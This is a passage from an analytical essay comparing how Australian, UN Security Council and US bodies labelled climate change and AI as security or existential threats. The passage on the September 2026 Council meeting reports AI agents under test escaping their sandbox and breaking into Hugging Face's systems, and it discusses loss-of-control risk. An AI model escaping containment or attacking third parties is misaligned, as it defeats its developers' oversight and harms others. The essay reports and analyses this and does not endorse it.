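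One explanation is that some things were easier to agree on than others. In 2018, seriously addressing the cause of the problem would have meant restricting coal and gas, and no committee with members from every party could have agreed on that. The word "existential" was easy to accept by comparison, particularly in a chapter that reported what witnesses had said. In 2024, the companies that an AI law would have burdened most were foreign, and Australian workers and artists stood to gain from it. Two inquiries are too few to prove this explanation, but it accounts for the pattern better than the evidence about either danger does.

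Different parties gave similar replies to the two inquiries. Coalition senators in 2018 thought existing arrangements were sufficient for climate change, and a Labor government in 2026 thought existing laws were a sufficient foundation for AI. In both cases, the work that followed was mostly assessment. Australia now has a public register of its climate risks, a secret study of the foreign ones, and an institute to test AI models. Its governments have been more willing to fund assessments of these dangers than to bind themselves to act on the findings. Labor's senators took this position on climate change in 2025, when they accepted the description of the threat but voted against every duty the chair had proposed in response.

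## The United Nations: climate change and AI before the Security Council

Most United Nations (UN) bodies, like Australian Senate committees, can only advise governments. The General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, can debate almost anything but only recommend what governments should do. The UN Charter requires every member state to carry out the decisions of the fifteen-member Security Council, so a security label could have more effect there than anywhere else.

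### What the Council can do with a threat

Before the Security Council can use its strongest powers, it must determine under Article 39 of the UN Charter that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Chapter VII then allows it to impose economic sanctions and, as a last resort, authorize force. A resolution needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. The other ten members serve two-year terms and have no veto.

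The audience for a security claim is fairly clear in the Security Council, where fifteen states vote in public, although securitization theorists often find such audiences hard to identify. A finding under Article 39 of the UN Charter allows the Council to take exceptional measures. The threat need not be military. In 2014, for example, the Council determined that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa threatened international peace and security.

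The political scientist Sabrina Arias, writing for Columbia University's school of international affairs (SIPA), uses HIV/AIDS to show what the Council can do for an issue. After the Council took up the epidemic in 2000, attention and funding rose dramatically. Arias contrasts this with diseases the Council did not take up, but she wrongly includes Ebola among them. Cheaper drugs and years of campaigning also helped raise spending on HIV. Her account of the drawbacks is more persuasive. Most developing countries lost their say, and the economic and human rights sides of the epidemic received less attention. A state outside the Council that asks it to take up a problem is handing that problem to fifteen governments, five of which are permanent members.

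### From the first climate debate to the 2021 veto

The United Kingdom brought climate change to the Council for debate in April 2007. Speakers focused on the danger of climate-related conflict, according to *Climate change and environmental security*, a study of the debate. Developing countries disagreed about the Council's role from the start. Pakistan, speaking for the main bloc of developing countries, objected that the Council was encroaching on the work of other UN bodies, while Papua New Guinea, speaking for the Pacific Islands Forum, compared the danger climate change posed to small islands with the danger from guns and bombs.

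In 2011 the Council agreed on a statement that climate change might, in the long run, aggravate existing threats to peace, a cautious form of the threat multiplier claim. Members later included climate change in resolutions on particular places, such as the Lake Chad basin in 2017. According to the website Climate Diplomacy, several presidents and prime ministers joined another debate in early 2021, and most speakers described warming as a collective security threat and a risk multiplier.

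Ireland and Niger, both elected members that year, then tried to turn the Council's scattered practice into a general rule. Their draft resolution would have made climate-related security risk "a central component" of the UN's strategies for preventing conflict. The wording, reproduced in Security Council Report's *Climate Change and Security* (2021), again presented climate change as a threat multiplier whose effects could lead to social tensions and so prolong conflicts or contribute to new ones. Crisis Group's *How UN Member States Divided Over Climate Security* (2021) called the text "relatively modest", since it was mainly meant to improve the UN's analysis of countries and regions already on the Council's agenda.

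The Council voted on the draft on 13 December 2021. Twelve members voted in favour, India and Russia voted against, and China abstained. The draft had three more votes than it needed, but Russia's vote was a veto. This was the Council's first vote on a general resolution on climate and security, a subject its members had discussed for fourteen years.

The UN Security Council's official record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2021), gives the arguments at length. Ireland's ambassador, Geraldine Byrne Nason, called the draft a modest first step that dealt with conflicts already before the Council, "no more, no less". She denied that it would set up a rival to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty under which nearly all countries negotiate on emissions. Niger's ambassador answered the same complaint by pointing out that the Council had adopted resolutions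 on COVID-19 even though the World Health Organization existed. He added that his government had never blamed insecurity on the climate alone.

Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, argued that the draft would create an automatic link between climate change and insecurity and distract from the real causes of particular wars. He doubted that peacekeepers could judge the effects of warming after a short training course. He called the text "a ticking time bomb" and said that, because warming affects every country, the text would give the Council a pretext to put any government that somebody disliked on its agenda.

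India's ambassador, T.S. Tirumurti, was more concerned with who would make the decisions. Under the climate convention, countries decide by consensus and developing countries can defend their interests. In the Council, he argued, a few states would have "a free hand", and several of them had caused much of the warming. He suspected rich countries of using security to cover up their failure to pay for climate action, and asked for $1 trillion in finance. According to the summary of his speech in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk*, China's delegate explicitly warned against the "securitization" of climate issues. He thought food shortages and the unfair distribution of resources were more likely to cause conflict, and recommended that the Council keep dealing with climate case by case.

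India's objection is stronger as a worry about precedent than as a reading of the draft, which would not have let the Council set any country's emissions. The worry had some basis, since even Arias, who does not oppose climate policy, thinks the resolution could have led to economic sanctions for harmful climate practices. Supporters also weakened their case a little by stressing how little the resolution would change, because such a small step was hardly worth dividing the Council over.

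Ireland pointed to the 113 states that had co-sponsored the draft, and Nebenzia replied that 80 had not. His count was correct, but he was wrong to infer that those 80 states did not support the draft. A state can support a text without sponsoring it, as Kenya and Viet Nam did when they voted in favour.

Kenya's ambassador, Martin Kimani, gave the speech that was most awkward for the draft's supporters. He reminded them that a month earlier, at the climate conference in Glasgow, some of its keenest backers had helped weaken earlier commitments to developing countries. He asked what they could promise in New York that they could not promise in Glasgow. He said that if the Council was going to deal with wars that climate change had made worse, it should have the courage to deal with the major emitters too.

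Russia, China and India had their own text on the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, which covered poverty, terrorism and weak local government as well as climate. Security Council Report (2022) describes it as a draft presidential statement, which is weaker than a resolution and requires every member's agreement. So even the opponents accepted that climate change can add to a conflict, and India's ambassador conceded that it may have done so in the Sahel, but they disputed whether this justified a general rule.

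*Scientific uptake in United Nations Security Council debates on climate change*, which covers 2007 to 2022, reports that Council members increasingly described the link between climate change and conflict as real but dependent on circumstances, much as researchers do. However, they seldom cited the research, and they did so selectively.

### The survival of particular nations

Some delegates went further and said that climate change threatens the existence of certain states. Estonia's representative cited this threat, especially to small islands, as one reason for supporting the draft. Niger's ambassador said that the very existence of landlocked countries "as geographical entities" was at stake. That claim is harder to defend, because desertification can ruin land without making it disappear.

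In September 2018, Pacific Islands Forum leaders met in Nauru and adopted the Boe Declaration on regional security, which describes climate change as "the single greatest threat to the livelihoods, security and wellbeing" of the Pacific's peoples. The declaration specifies whose security is at stake, which speakers on this subject often fail to do, and makes no claim about human extinction. Australia, a Forum member, joined the declaration four months after one of its Senate committees published a definition of existential risk. The declaration is a political commitment, so no court can enforce it.

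Vanuatu, a Forum member, then led a campaign for a legal opinion from the International Court of Justice, the UN's main judicial body. In March 2023 the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, asked the court what international law requires of states on climate change. The judges answered unanimously on 23 July 2025. They wrote of an "urgent and existential threat" and, near the end, of "an existential problem of planetary proportions" that imperils all forms of life.

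Read literally, the second phrase goes further than Bostrom's definition, since it covers every species. But the judges were not asked to estimate the chance of human extinction, and they did not. They used the phrase to describe why the question matters. The legal duties in the opinion do not depend on it, or on the word "existential". They come from the climate treaties and from customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. Each state must take care to prevent significant harm to the climate, and licensing or subsidizing fossil fuels may count as a failure to do so. A state that fails may have to stop the conduct and, if the victim can show a sufficiently direct causal link, pay compensation.

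The opinion has legal authority but is not itself binding, and it gives the Security Council no new powers. Its most useful finding for island states may be that a state does not necessarily cease to exist when it loses one of the elements that made it a state, such as its territory. A country submerged by rising seas could therefore keep its seat at the UN, and perhaps its rights over the sea around it. This finding protects the state's legal status but does not help its people stay in their homes.

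### Who uses security language about the climate

Under securitization theory, the states in most danger should speak of security most often. Arias (2022) tested this in *Who Securitizes?* using the climate speeches governments gave at the General Assembly's annual meetings from 1970 to 2014. There were too many to read consistently by hand, so she used a machine learning model to code whether each speech treated climate change as a security matter.

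Contrary to the theory, the five permanent members were 5.4 percentage points more likely than other states to use security language, and small island states were 6.4 points less likely. Security concerns made up just over 15 percent of the climate debate, so Arias concludes that the discussion as a whole was not securitized. She attributes the difference between states to control of the agenda. Permanent members gain power when an issue moves to the Council, while island states lose power and also care about finance, development and human rights, which the Council tends to push aside.

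The explanation is plausible, but the measure depends on a fine distinction. Island leaders did describe rising seas as a danger but, according to Arias, not in a way that implied a role for the Council. That is hard for a model or a person to judge. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had people and language models recode samples from fourteen political science studies. They included Arias's study as a deliberately hard case because even specialists struggle to define climate securitization. Across the fourteen studies, the models tended to disagree about the same texts that divided human readers. A gap of five or six points could shift if the coding rules changed.

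The permanent members were also split, which their average does not show. NUPI's *Climate Change in the United Nations Security Council* presents a researcher's finding that the United Kingdom, the United States and France treated climate change as an existential threat in Council debates, while China and Russia would discuss it only case by case. All five would gain from a larger role for the Council, so agenda control cannot by itself explain why two of them resisted. Arias argues that permanent members also worry about the Council's legitimacy and avoid overreaching when most states have not asked them to act.

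Tuvalu and the Maldives, two of the three countries Arias names as the most threatened, co-sponsored the 2021 draft, as did every other UN member in the Pacific Islands Forum except Kiribati. Rasheed (2023), in *Island Studies Journal*, treats the island states as active participants in the Council's debate, with a broader idea of security than the great powers have. Her data end in 2014, so the island states may have changed their minds since. Or they may have been willing to let the Council handle a small part of the problem as long as negotiations on emissions stayed in their existing forum, a condition Ireland kept repeating.

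### AI: four formal meetings

The United Kingdom also convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI, on 18 July 2023. Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences invited to brief the Council, said that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. According to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, he saw a near-term risk because people had found no way to protect themselves against AI's use of human weakness, and a long-term risk because nobody had given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humans. Both arguments concern what is possible, and he did not estimate the probability of either risk.

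The diplomats mostly discussed matters other than existential risk. Ecuador's delegate used the word "existential", but he was referring to robots on the battlefield. Several others wanted humans to keep control of weapons. China's ambassador compared badly governed AI to a "runaway horse", according to Reuters' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023), and asked for equal access to the technology for developing countries. The American delegate warned against using AI to censor or repress people. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke about biological weapons and systems whose behaviour their makers could not predict. He told the members that governments could not leave AI to private companies.

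The United States convened the second meeting in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), and South Korea convened the third on 24 September 2025. Members at the third meeting were worried about military misuse and digital inequality, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*, and disagreed about whether to govern AI centrally or country by country. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said his government wanted no international body to exercise "centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

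On 23 September 2026, France convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped from their closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. A week before the meeting, President Trump had dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax "even wilder" than "the Global Warming Scam", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026).

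Four outsiders briefed the members. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports both remarks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called the dangers "real and imminent". He listed catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He acknowledged that many people saw the companies' warnings as a marketing stunt, but said that independent experts had confirmed the behaviour he described.

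Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, was the only one of the four whose company the agents had attacked. He drew a different lesson from the others, that the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI, both between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and the rest. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he warned the Council against letting science-fiction imagery drive its decisions. He also wanted more open-source AI and fuller disclosure of incidents.

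The July break-in is stronger evidence than anything Yi Zeng had in 2023. It shows that AI agents can act against their developers' intentions and damage a third party, but not that people would be permanently unable to stop such systems, as full loss of control requires, let alone that humanity would die out. Amodei's phrase "if managed poorly" stands in for most of the steps between the break-in and those outcomes.

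The briefers proposed fairly practical measures. Amodei called for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, ways for states to verify each other's commitments, and common tests for loss of control and misuse. Altman and Bengio wanted shared systems for reporting incidents. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said of the executives' warnings, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." The meeting was a briefing and ended without a resolution.

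### What the Council has decided about AI

So far the Council has decided very little. *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 assessment from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, credits the members with repeated debates and some statements, but finds that they have no regular access to technical experts and have barely considered when AI might amount to a threat to the peace under Article 39. The permanent members would have to agree to a new committee or a separate agenda item, and they don't. The Center expects more progress on using AI for mediation and peacekeeping than on military AI, which some permanent members are developing. It also thinks the debates may matter because phrases such as "meaningful human control" can help to form customary law if governments repeat them often enough, which is possible but would be slow.

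Four of the Security Council's fifteen members issued a joint statement on AI and security at the end of 2025, according to Pytlak's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, but they could not speak for the whole Council. The General Assembly has created most of the new institutions, including the scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every country. In 2026, 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

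Secretary-General António Guterres has tried to connect the two subjects. On 16 September 2026 he called runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities "three existential threats", according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). He seems to have used "existential" loosely, to mean roughly "most important", since inequality can ruin lives and bring down governments but hardly anyone thinks it could end the human species. He was more specific when he addressed the Council again in November. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common baselines for frontier AI, independent oversight and a treaty on autonomous weapons, and warned that linking AI to the command of nuclear weapons was "a recipe for catastrophe".

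### The two records side by side

The permanent members' positions matter most because any of them can block a resolution. The table compares their votes on the climate draft with their statements on AI in September 2026. The accounts of those statements come from ABC News and, for France and Russia, from the Chinese-language news report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026).

| Permanent member | Climate draft, December 2021 | AI, September 2026 |
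|---|---|---|
| China | abstained; opposed "securitization" | each country free to choose its technology; open-source models |
| France | in favour | common rules within the UN |
| Russia | against (veto) | controls set by each state; talks between governments, by consensus |
| United Kingdom | in favour | a single set of global standards |
| United States | in favour | no new global governance structure |

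Russia's position on AI is nearly the same as its position on climate change. The American position has reversed between the two, though the US administration also changed in between. A binding resolution on frontier AI would probably now face an American veto, and perhaps a Russian one.

The objections are less alike than they appear in the table. In 2021, Russia and India could argue that climate change already had a forum, with a treaty and thirty years of negotiation behind it. AI has no such treaty, and the panel and the dialogue are new and can only advise. A government that keeps frontier AI out of the Council therefore has no better-equipped forum to send it to. Kratsios did not claim that one existed, and he objected to global governance of AI in any forum.

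The warnings also came from different sources. Ireland and Niger wrote the 2021 climate draft, and many of the states that backed it, including most of the Pacific islands, suffer from warming far more than they contribute to it. On AI, the heads of two companies that build the most capable systems asked governments for common rules. They know the technology better than diplomats do, but their companies would be subject to those rules, so they have an interest in shaping them.

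The strength of the claims had little to do with what members were asked to accept. Ireland and Niger made a limited claim about climate change, for which there was reasonable evidence, and put a limited text to the vote. Speakers on AI raised the survival of humanity, but nobody tabled a text. Supporters of the label found out exactly who would agree to it only in the case of climate change, although the vote makes the climate record look like the greater failure.

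Arias's idea about agenda control fits part of this history well. The United Kingdom opened the Council's discussion of both climate change and AI, and France convened the 2026 meeting. Arias suggests that these two countries, whose influence elsewhere has declined, have a particular interest in keeping the Council important. The United States needs the Council less on AI because most of the leading companies are American, and the US government can decide on its own whether to regulate them.

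## The United States on climate change: a security label adopted and withdrawn

In December 2021 the United States voted in the Security Council to make climate-related risks a regular part of the UN's work on conflict. Four years later, President Trump published a National Security Strategy that mentions climate change only as an ideology to reject. The change of president explains this reversal far better than new scientific findings do. Since 2007, American administrations have adopted and dropped the security label, while Congress has written a narrower version into law.

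### Eleven retired officers

In 2006 the CNA Corporation, a research organization partly funded by the US Department of Defense, assembled eleven retired admirals and generals to study how climate change would affect national security. All had held three- or four-star rank, according to LSU Law's *Climate Change Threats to National Security*. Sherri Goodman, the former defence official who later gave evidence in Canberra, directed the study. Gordon Sullivan, a former Army chief of staff, chaired the group, called the Military Advisory Board.

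The board's report, the CNA Corporation's *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change* (2007), came out in April 2007, the month of the Security Council's first climate debate. It described climate change as a "threat multiplier", a term Goodman had coined. The officers expected warming to cause larger disasters and to lower living standards that were already marginal in much of Asia, Africa and the Middle East. People would then need more than their governments could provide, and political instability would follow. This scenario did not include the fall of the United States or human extinction. The officers recommended that the government define climate change as a national security threat and include its consequences in military planning, according to the Wilson Center (2007), a Washington research institute that held an event on the report.

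Officers were well suited to deliver this message. Commanders are used to making decisions with incomplete or conflicting information and weighing the consequences of doing nothing, whereas politicians could cite scientific uncertainty as a reason to wait. Officers probably also had more credibility with conservative audiences than environmental campaigners did, and retired officers could speak more freely than those still serving. In *The Cost of Inaction*, Goodman (2014) openly drew on this credibility, telling the Senate Budget Committee that she was presenting the "collective wisdom" of the sixteen admirals and generals then on the board, as well as her own views.

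Military rank is a reason to trust these officers about what armed forces may have to do, but it is not evidence of how far the planet will warm. The board relied on briefings from scientists for that, as one of its members, the retired vice admiral Gaffney (2007), explained in his slides. In 2014, the board made a stronger claim, calling climate change a "catalyst for conflict". Mogelgaard (2014), in *Among Climate Threats, Military Leaders See Population Growth, Natural Resources*, took this to mean a more direct and immediate risk.

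Within a year, Congress took up the planning recommendation. In the defence act for fiscal year 2008, it required the next National Security Strategy and National Defense Strategy to include guidance on the risks of climate change to military missions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Climate Change and Adaptation* (2023). The label therefore had some support in law before Barack Obama became president.

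### The wording of four national strategies

A president sets out the country's aims and the dangers it faces in a National Security Strategy. It is a statement of policy, so the next president can replace it without Congress's approval. The four most relevant strategies describe climate change as follows.

| Year | President | Wording | What the wording presents as the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
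| 2015 | Obama | "an urgent and growing threat to our national security" | disasters, refugee flows, and conflicts over food and water |
| 2017 | Trump | no mention of climate change as a threat; opposes an "anti-growth energy agenda" | the economic cost of climate policy |
| 2022 | Biden | the greatest shared problem, "potentially existential for all nations" | the survival of states |
| 2025 | Trump | rejects "disastrous 'climate change' and 'Net Zero' ideologies" | climate policy itself |

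The 2022 wording is less sweeping than it first appears. *All about Trump's revised National Security Strategy* (The Washington Times, 2025) quotes Biden as ranking climate change first among "shared problems", but he did not rank it above rivals such as China and Russia. The word "potentially" makes the claim hard to disprove. The phrase "for all nations" extends the political sense of an existential threat to every country, but this is still not existential risk in the strict sense.

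Trump's 2025 strategy still uses security language, but applies it to climate policy instead of warming. E&E News' *White House says the real threat is climate policy* quotes a passage in which he claims that the ideologies he rejects "threaten the United States, and subsidize our adversaries". Semafor's *Trump elevates fossil fuels in national security plan* reports that the same strategy makes fossil and nuclear energy central to competition with rivals. The passage quoted by E&E News describes the harm he sees in responding to climate change, but does not address whether warming endangers Americans.

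Trump's 2017 strategy dropped the security label for climate change, but it had much less effect on the rest of the government than his 2025 strategy. James Mattis, his first defence secretary, called climate change a destabilizing force in 2017. That December, Congress declared it "a direct threat to the national security of the United States" in a defence act that Trump signed. Dan Coats, who oversaw the intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence, continued to include it in his annual threat reports. In the 2019 report, his analysts warned that it was likely to fuel "competition for resources, economic distress, and social discontent" (quoted in Sikorsky, 2026, *US Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change*). Departments can thus keep using the label after a president drops it from his own strategy, if he lets them.

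### Biden, Austin and the word "existential"

Joe Biden restored the label in January 2021 through an executive order, a presidential instruction to government departments that needs no vote in Congress. He directed the defence secretary and the country's most senior military officer to take climate into account in the National Defense Strategy and similar plans, and the intelligence agencies to assess how climate change affects national security. The White House had already decided to treat climate change as a security matter when it asked for that assessment.

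Lloyd Austin, Biden's defence secretary, said in 2021 that of the threats his department faced, "few of them truly deserve to be called existential. The climate crisis does." The Miami Herald's *Hegseth says climate change is ‘crap.’* reports the remark, in which Austin did not specify whose existence was at stake.

His department then produced an analysis of climate risks, an adaptation plan and a climate strategy for each service. Officials assessed how exposed every major base in the United States was to climate hazards. They planned to train troops for extreme weather and to secure supply chains, and the Army aimed to make its fleet of light, non-combat vehicles all-electric by 2027. These were sensible administrative steps and, like the Australian senators' proposals of 2018, involved no exceptional measures. Tom Ellison of the Center for Climate and Security said in WFAE's *Among the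 Trump administration's first Pentagon cuts* (2025) that the Pentagon did essentially nothing on climate for purely environmental reasons, because the work always related to its mission. This is a good defence of the programmes, as he intended, but it also suggests that Austin's department was mostly protecting its ability to fight.

### What the 2021 intelligence estimate supports

In October 2021, the National Intelligence Council published the assessment Biden had ordered, *Climate Change and International Responses Increasing Challenges to US National Security* (2021). It was the first National Intelligence Estimate on climate change. Such estimates represent the consensus of all eighteen US intelligence organizations, according to the White House's *Prioritizing Climate in Foreign Policy and National Security* (2021). This one is better evidence than Austin's remark because the analysts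 stated how far ahead they were looking, how confident they were and what would change their minds.

The analysts reached three main judgements about the period to 2040. Governments would argue more about who should cut emissions and who should pay. The physical effects of climate change would worsen disputes between countries, for example over the Arctic, shared rivers, migration, and attempts by one country to cool the planet alone. Developing countries would suffer the greatest harm, which would raise their risk of instability and possibly of internal conflict. They named eleven countries of particular concern, including Afghanistan, Haiti, Iraq and Pakistan, and two especially vulnerable regions, Central Africa and the small island states of the Pacific.

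The estimate does not support the word "existential" in the strict sense. The analysts relied on the broad scientific consensus and set aside two small minorities, those who think climate change does not exist and those who regard it as "a near-term existential threat to humanity". The estimate offers little support for the word even in the political sense. The analysts forecast that no island nation would disappear by 2040, although they expected waves to flood about a fifth of the land of low-lying Pacific islands every year. An annex describes a country that fears "the existential threat from sea level rise" and starts a cooling programme, but this is a scenario that might change the analysts' conclusions, not a prediction.

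The estimate supports the threat multiplier claim. The analysts wrote that climate change "will increasingly exacerbate risks to US national security interests", but they had only low to moderate confidence in how physical changes in the climate would affect those interests. They were much more confident about the warming itself, adopting federal scientists' high confidence in global temperature projections. The later steps are harder to predict because they depend on what people and governments do, and the analysts noted that it is hard to connect climate models to models of society.

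The estimate covered only the following twenty years and excluded damage inside the United States. The analysts expected the effects to intensify after 2050 and continue well beyond 2100. They reported scientists' concern that the risks could become catastrophic above 2°C if parts of the climate system have tipping points, and that science could not yet adequately predict when the world might reach one. The estimate therefore does not refute the claim that climate change could be existential in the long run, but it gives no evidence for it either. Austin, however, was describing a threat his department already faced.

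The intelligence agencies' estimate gives some support to the worry in Trump's 2025 strategy that climate policy could strengthen a rival. Its analysts noted that China controlled more than half of the world's capacity to process many of the minerals needed for clean energy. But they considered that danger together with the physical effects of warming, whereas Trump's strategy mentions only the harm from climate policy.

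### The withdrawal from 2025

Trump rescinded Biden's order as one of the first acts of his second term. His defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cancelled nearly a hundred studies on climate change and security. Democratic lawmakers protested that ignoring these risks endangered the country, according to Reuters' *Democratic lawmakers slam Pentagon for scrapping climate studies* (2025).

On 17 March 2025 Hegseth told senior leaders in a memorandum that climate considerations were "unrelated to the Department's mission" (Department of Defense, 2025). He ordered them to remove references to climate change from mission statements and to stop planning or budgeting for climate initiatives in the department's long-term spending programme. But he exempted work to assess the effects of weather on operations, reduce weather-related risks and make bases more resilient. The exemption covers much of what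 the Pentagon had called climate adaptation, but not mitigation, and the department has since retreated from cutting its emissions.

Eight days later Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, presented the annual threat assessment to the Senate. For the first time in more than a decade, it did not mention climate change, Axios reported in *Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list* (2025). According to Musto, a reporter for The Independent, Gabbard told senators that awareness of the environment in which the agencies operate was "a given", and that she had focused on the most critical threats. Later that year she gutted the National Intelligence Council office that covered climate and the environment, claiming it pushed a political agenda.

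Gabbard's explanation is about priorities, and a yearly list of threats does have to leave things out, but her explanation is less convincing because the 2026 assessment, which she released on 18 March 2026, relies on some of the reasoning that analysts used in 2021. It predicts that extreme weather will indirectly drive migration by worsening food and economic security in poor countries, "particularly in Central America". The 2021 estimate made much the same point about the region's farmers. The 2026 assessment also has a section on an Arctic that is becoming more "accessible", without explaining that the ice is melting. Sikorsky, who writes for the Center for Climate and Security and wants governments to do more on the subject, calls this politicized analysis and says the agencies kept their independence during Trump's first term.

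### Which measures the law protected

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, which sets policy for the armed forces and authorizes spending. Separate appropriations acts provide the money. A duty in a defense authorization act remains law after a president leaves office, until Congress repeals it or it expires. The table shows how much difference this made.

| Measure | Basis | Position by 2026 |
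|---|---|---|
| Climate in defence and intelligence planning | Biden's executive order | rescinded in January 2025 |
| Biden-era Pentagon climate plans | department policy | scrapped |
| Climate in the annual threat assessment | intelligence director's choice | absent in 2025 and 2026 |
| Climate Security Advisory Council | statute with an end date | expired in December 2024 |
| Disaster resilience in base master plans | statute | in force, with gaps |
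| Climate Resilience Infrastructure Initiative | statute | in force |

The duty to plan for base resilience has had the clearest effect. Since 2020, federal law has required the master plans of major military installations to identify natural hazards and projects to reduce the damage. Days after Hegseth's memorandum, the Pentagon reissued its guidance on these plans. The 2022 version used the word "climate" 54 times. The new version omits the word but still includes instructions to identify and reduce the risks from extreme weather, which is a legal duty Hegseth could not abolish.

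The infrastructure initiative still has "climate" in its name. The law behind it, the U.S. Code's *Department of Defense Climate Resilience Infrastructure Initiative* (as of April 2026), requires the defence secretary to protect critical facilities and training land against extreme weather, and to take "appropriate actions" to use more low-emission energy where this is cost-effective over the life of the investment. The protection work continues. The emissions duty is also still law, but the word "appropriate" gives wide discretion to the secretary, who has called such work "climate change crap".

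Congress limited how long its own advisory council would last. It created the council in December 2019, during Trump's first term, to bring intelligence analysts and government climate scientists together. The council's scientists later reviewed the science in the 2021 estimate. The U.S. Code's *Climate Security Advisory Council* records that Congress first gave the council four years, then extended it to the end of 2025, and in December 2023 moved its end date up to the end of 2024. The council therefore expired three weeks before Trump returned to office. A January 2022 bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Climate Security Intelligence Act of 2022* (2022), would have made the council permanent, but Congress did not enact that change.

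Even a permanent duty needs someone to enforce it. The 2018 defence act required the Pentagon to name the ten bases in each service most vulnerable to climate change. Three members of the House Armed Services Committee found that the resulting report did not meet the criteria and asked for another, and the services supplied their lists later in 2019. *Military Installations* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, found similar weaknesses. The Pentagon had not fully tracked what natural disasters cost it, and its guidance did not cover how bases should use their resilience plans when rebuilding. The department accepted all five of GAO's recommendations.

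The department had put the damage from extreme weather at more than $15 billion over a decade. That is a good reason to prepare, but it does not measure the harm from climate change, because some of those storms would have struck without any warming, and one of the costliest disasters at the twelve bases GAO examined was a pair of earthquakes.

Congress has also changed its language. The defence act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, "does not authorize any climate change programs", according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Restoring Lethality and the Warrior Ethos Legislative Summary*. Yet it strengthens the military's ability to fight wildfires, raises the cost limit for replacing buildings destroyed by disasters, and requires commanders to identify the main risks to water supplies on bases. It also orders a study of extreme weather at the service academies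 (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Senate passed it 77 to 20. In *Preparing for Disaster* (2025), the former Pentagon official John Conger describes the act as narrower and more pragmatic than earlier ones, which had emphasized long-term resilience and assessments of climate risk. In June 2026, a House committee added bipartisan amendments on weather resilience to the bill for fiscal year 2027, according to *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA* (Picon and Davidson, 2026).

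Base protection survived partly because it had a statute behind it and partly because it was plainly useful to commanders of both parties. As Conger told the Miami Herald, if the road to a base is flooded, "that's a problem", whatever anyone calls it. Low-emission energy also had a statute, but the new leadership saw little use for it, and funding for hybrid and electric military vehicles has fallen. The word "existential" had neither a statute behind it nor a practical military use. Austin could introduce it without persuading Congress, so his successor could drop it just as easily. Congress's agreement would have lasted, but Congress had accepted only the much weaker claims that storms and floods damage bases and that climate change threatens national security.

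*Managing Disaster at the US Department of Defense* (Conger, 2026) advises people who care about climate security to adapt, at least for 2026, by talking to the Pentagon about particular disasters and their effect on military capability. It calls disasters and resilience "proxy topics", and members of Congress already use them. At a hearing in March 2026, one representative asked about flooding at the Naval Academy and another about extreme heat and the power grid.

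The approach works well for repairs but less well for planning decades ahead. After Hurricane Michael wrecked Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida in 2018, the Air Force began rebuilding it with floors more than a foot above the ground, to keep them dry through 75 years of sea-level rise. Engineers need sea-level projections to set that height, because records of past storms don't show how far the sea will rise. Goodman told the Miami Herald that the government has stopped investing in this predictive work because "climate" has become "a dirty word".

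## The United States on AI: extinction warnings and the race with China

American politicians disagree about whether climate change is a security problem. Hardly anyone in Washington doubts that AI is one, but there are two competing views of where the danger lies.

| | Extinction warning | Race argument |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs protection | humanity, Americans included | the United States |
| From what | loss of control over AI, or its use for mass killing | China taking the lead in AI |
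| Measure proposed | slow down, license or ban the most capable models | build faster, with few rules |

The extinction warning is an attempt at macrosecuritization, since the people who give it want to protect all of humanity. The race argument is a traditional national security argument, in which the threat is a rival state. Both could be true, because AI might endanger everyone and a Chinese lead might also endanger the United States. But they conflict over policy, because slowing American AI development to reduce the risk of extinction could let China take the lead.

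### Safeguards in the name of dominance

In August 2023, three months after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed that developers of advanced AI be required to register with a federal agency and obtain licences. Four other senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, published a framework for mitigating "extreme risks" in April 2024. Romney spoke of "enormous risks to national security and our humanity at large" (Office of Sen. Jack Reed, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*).

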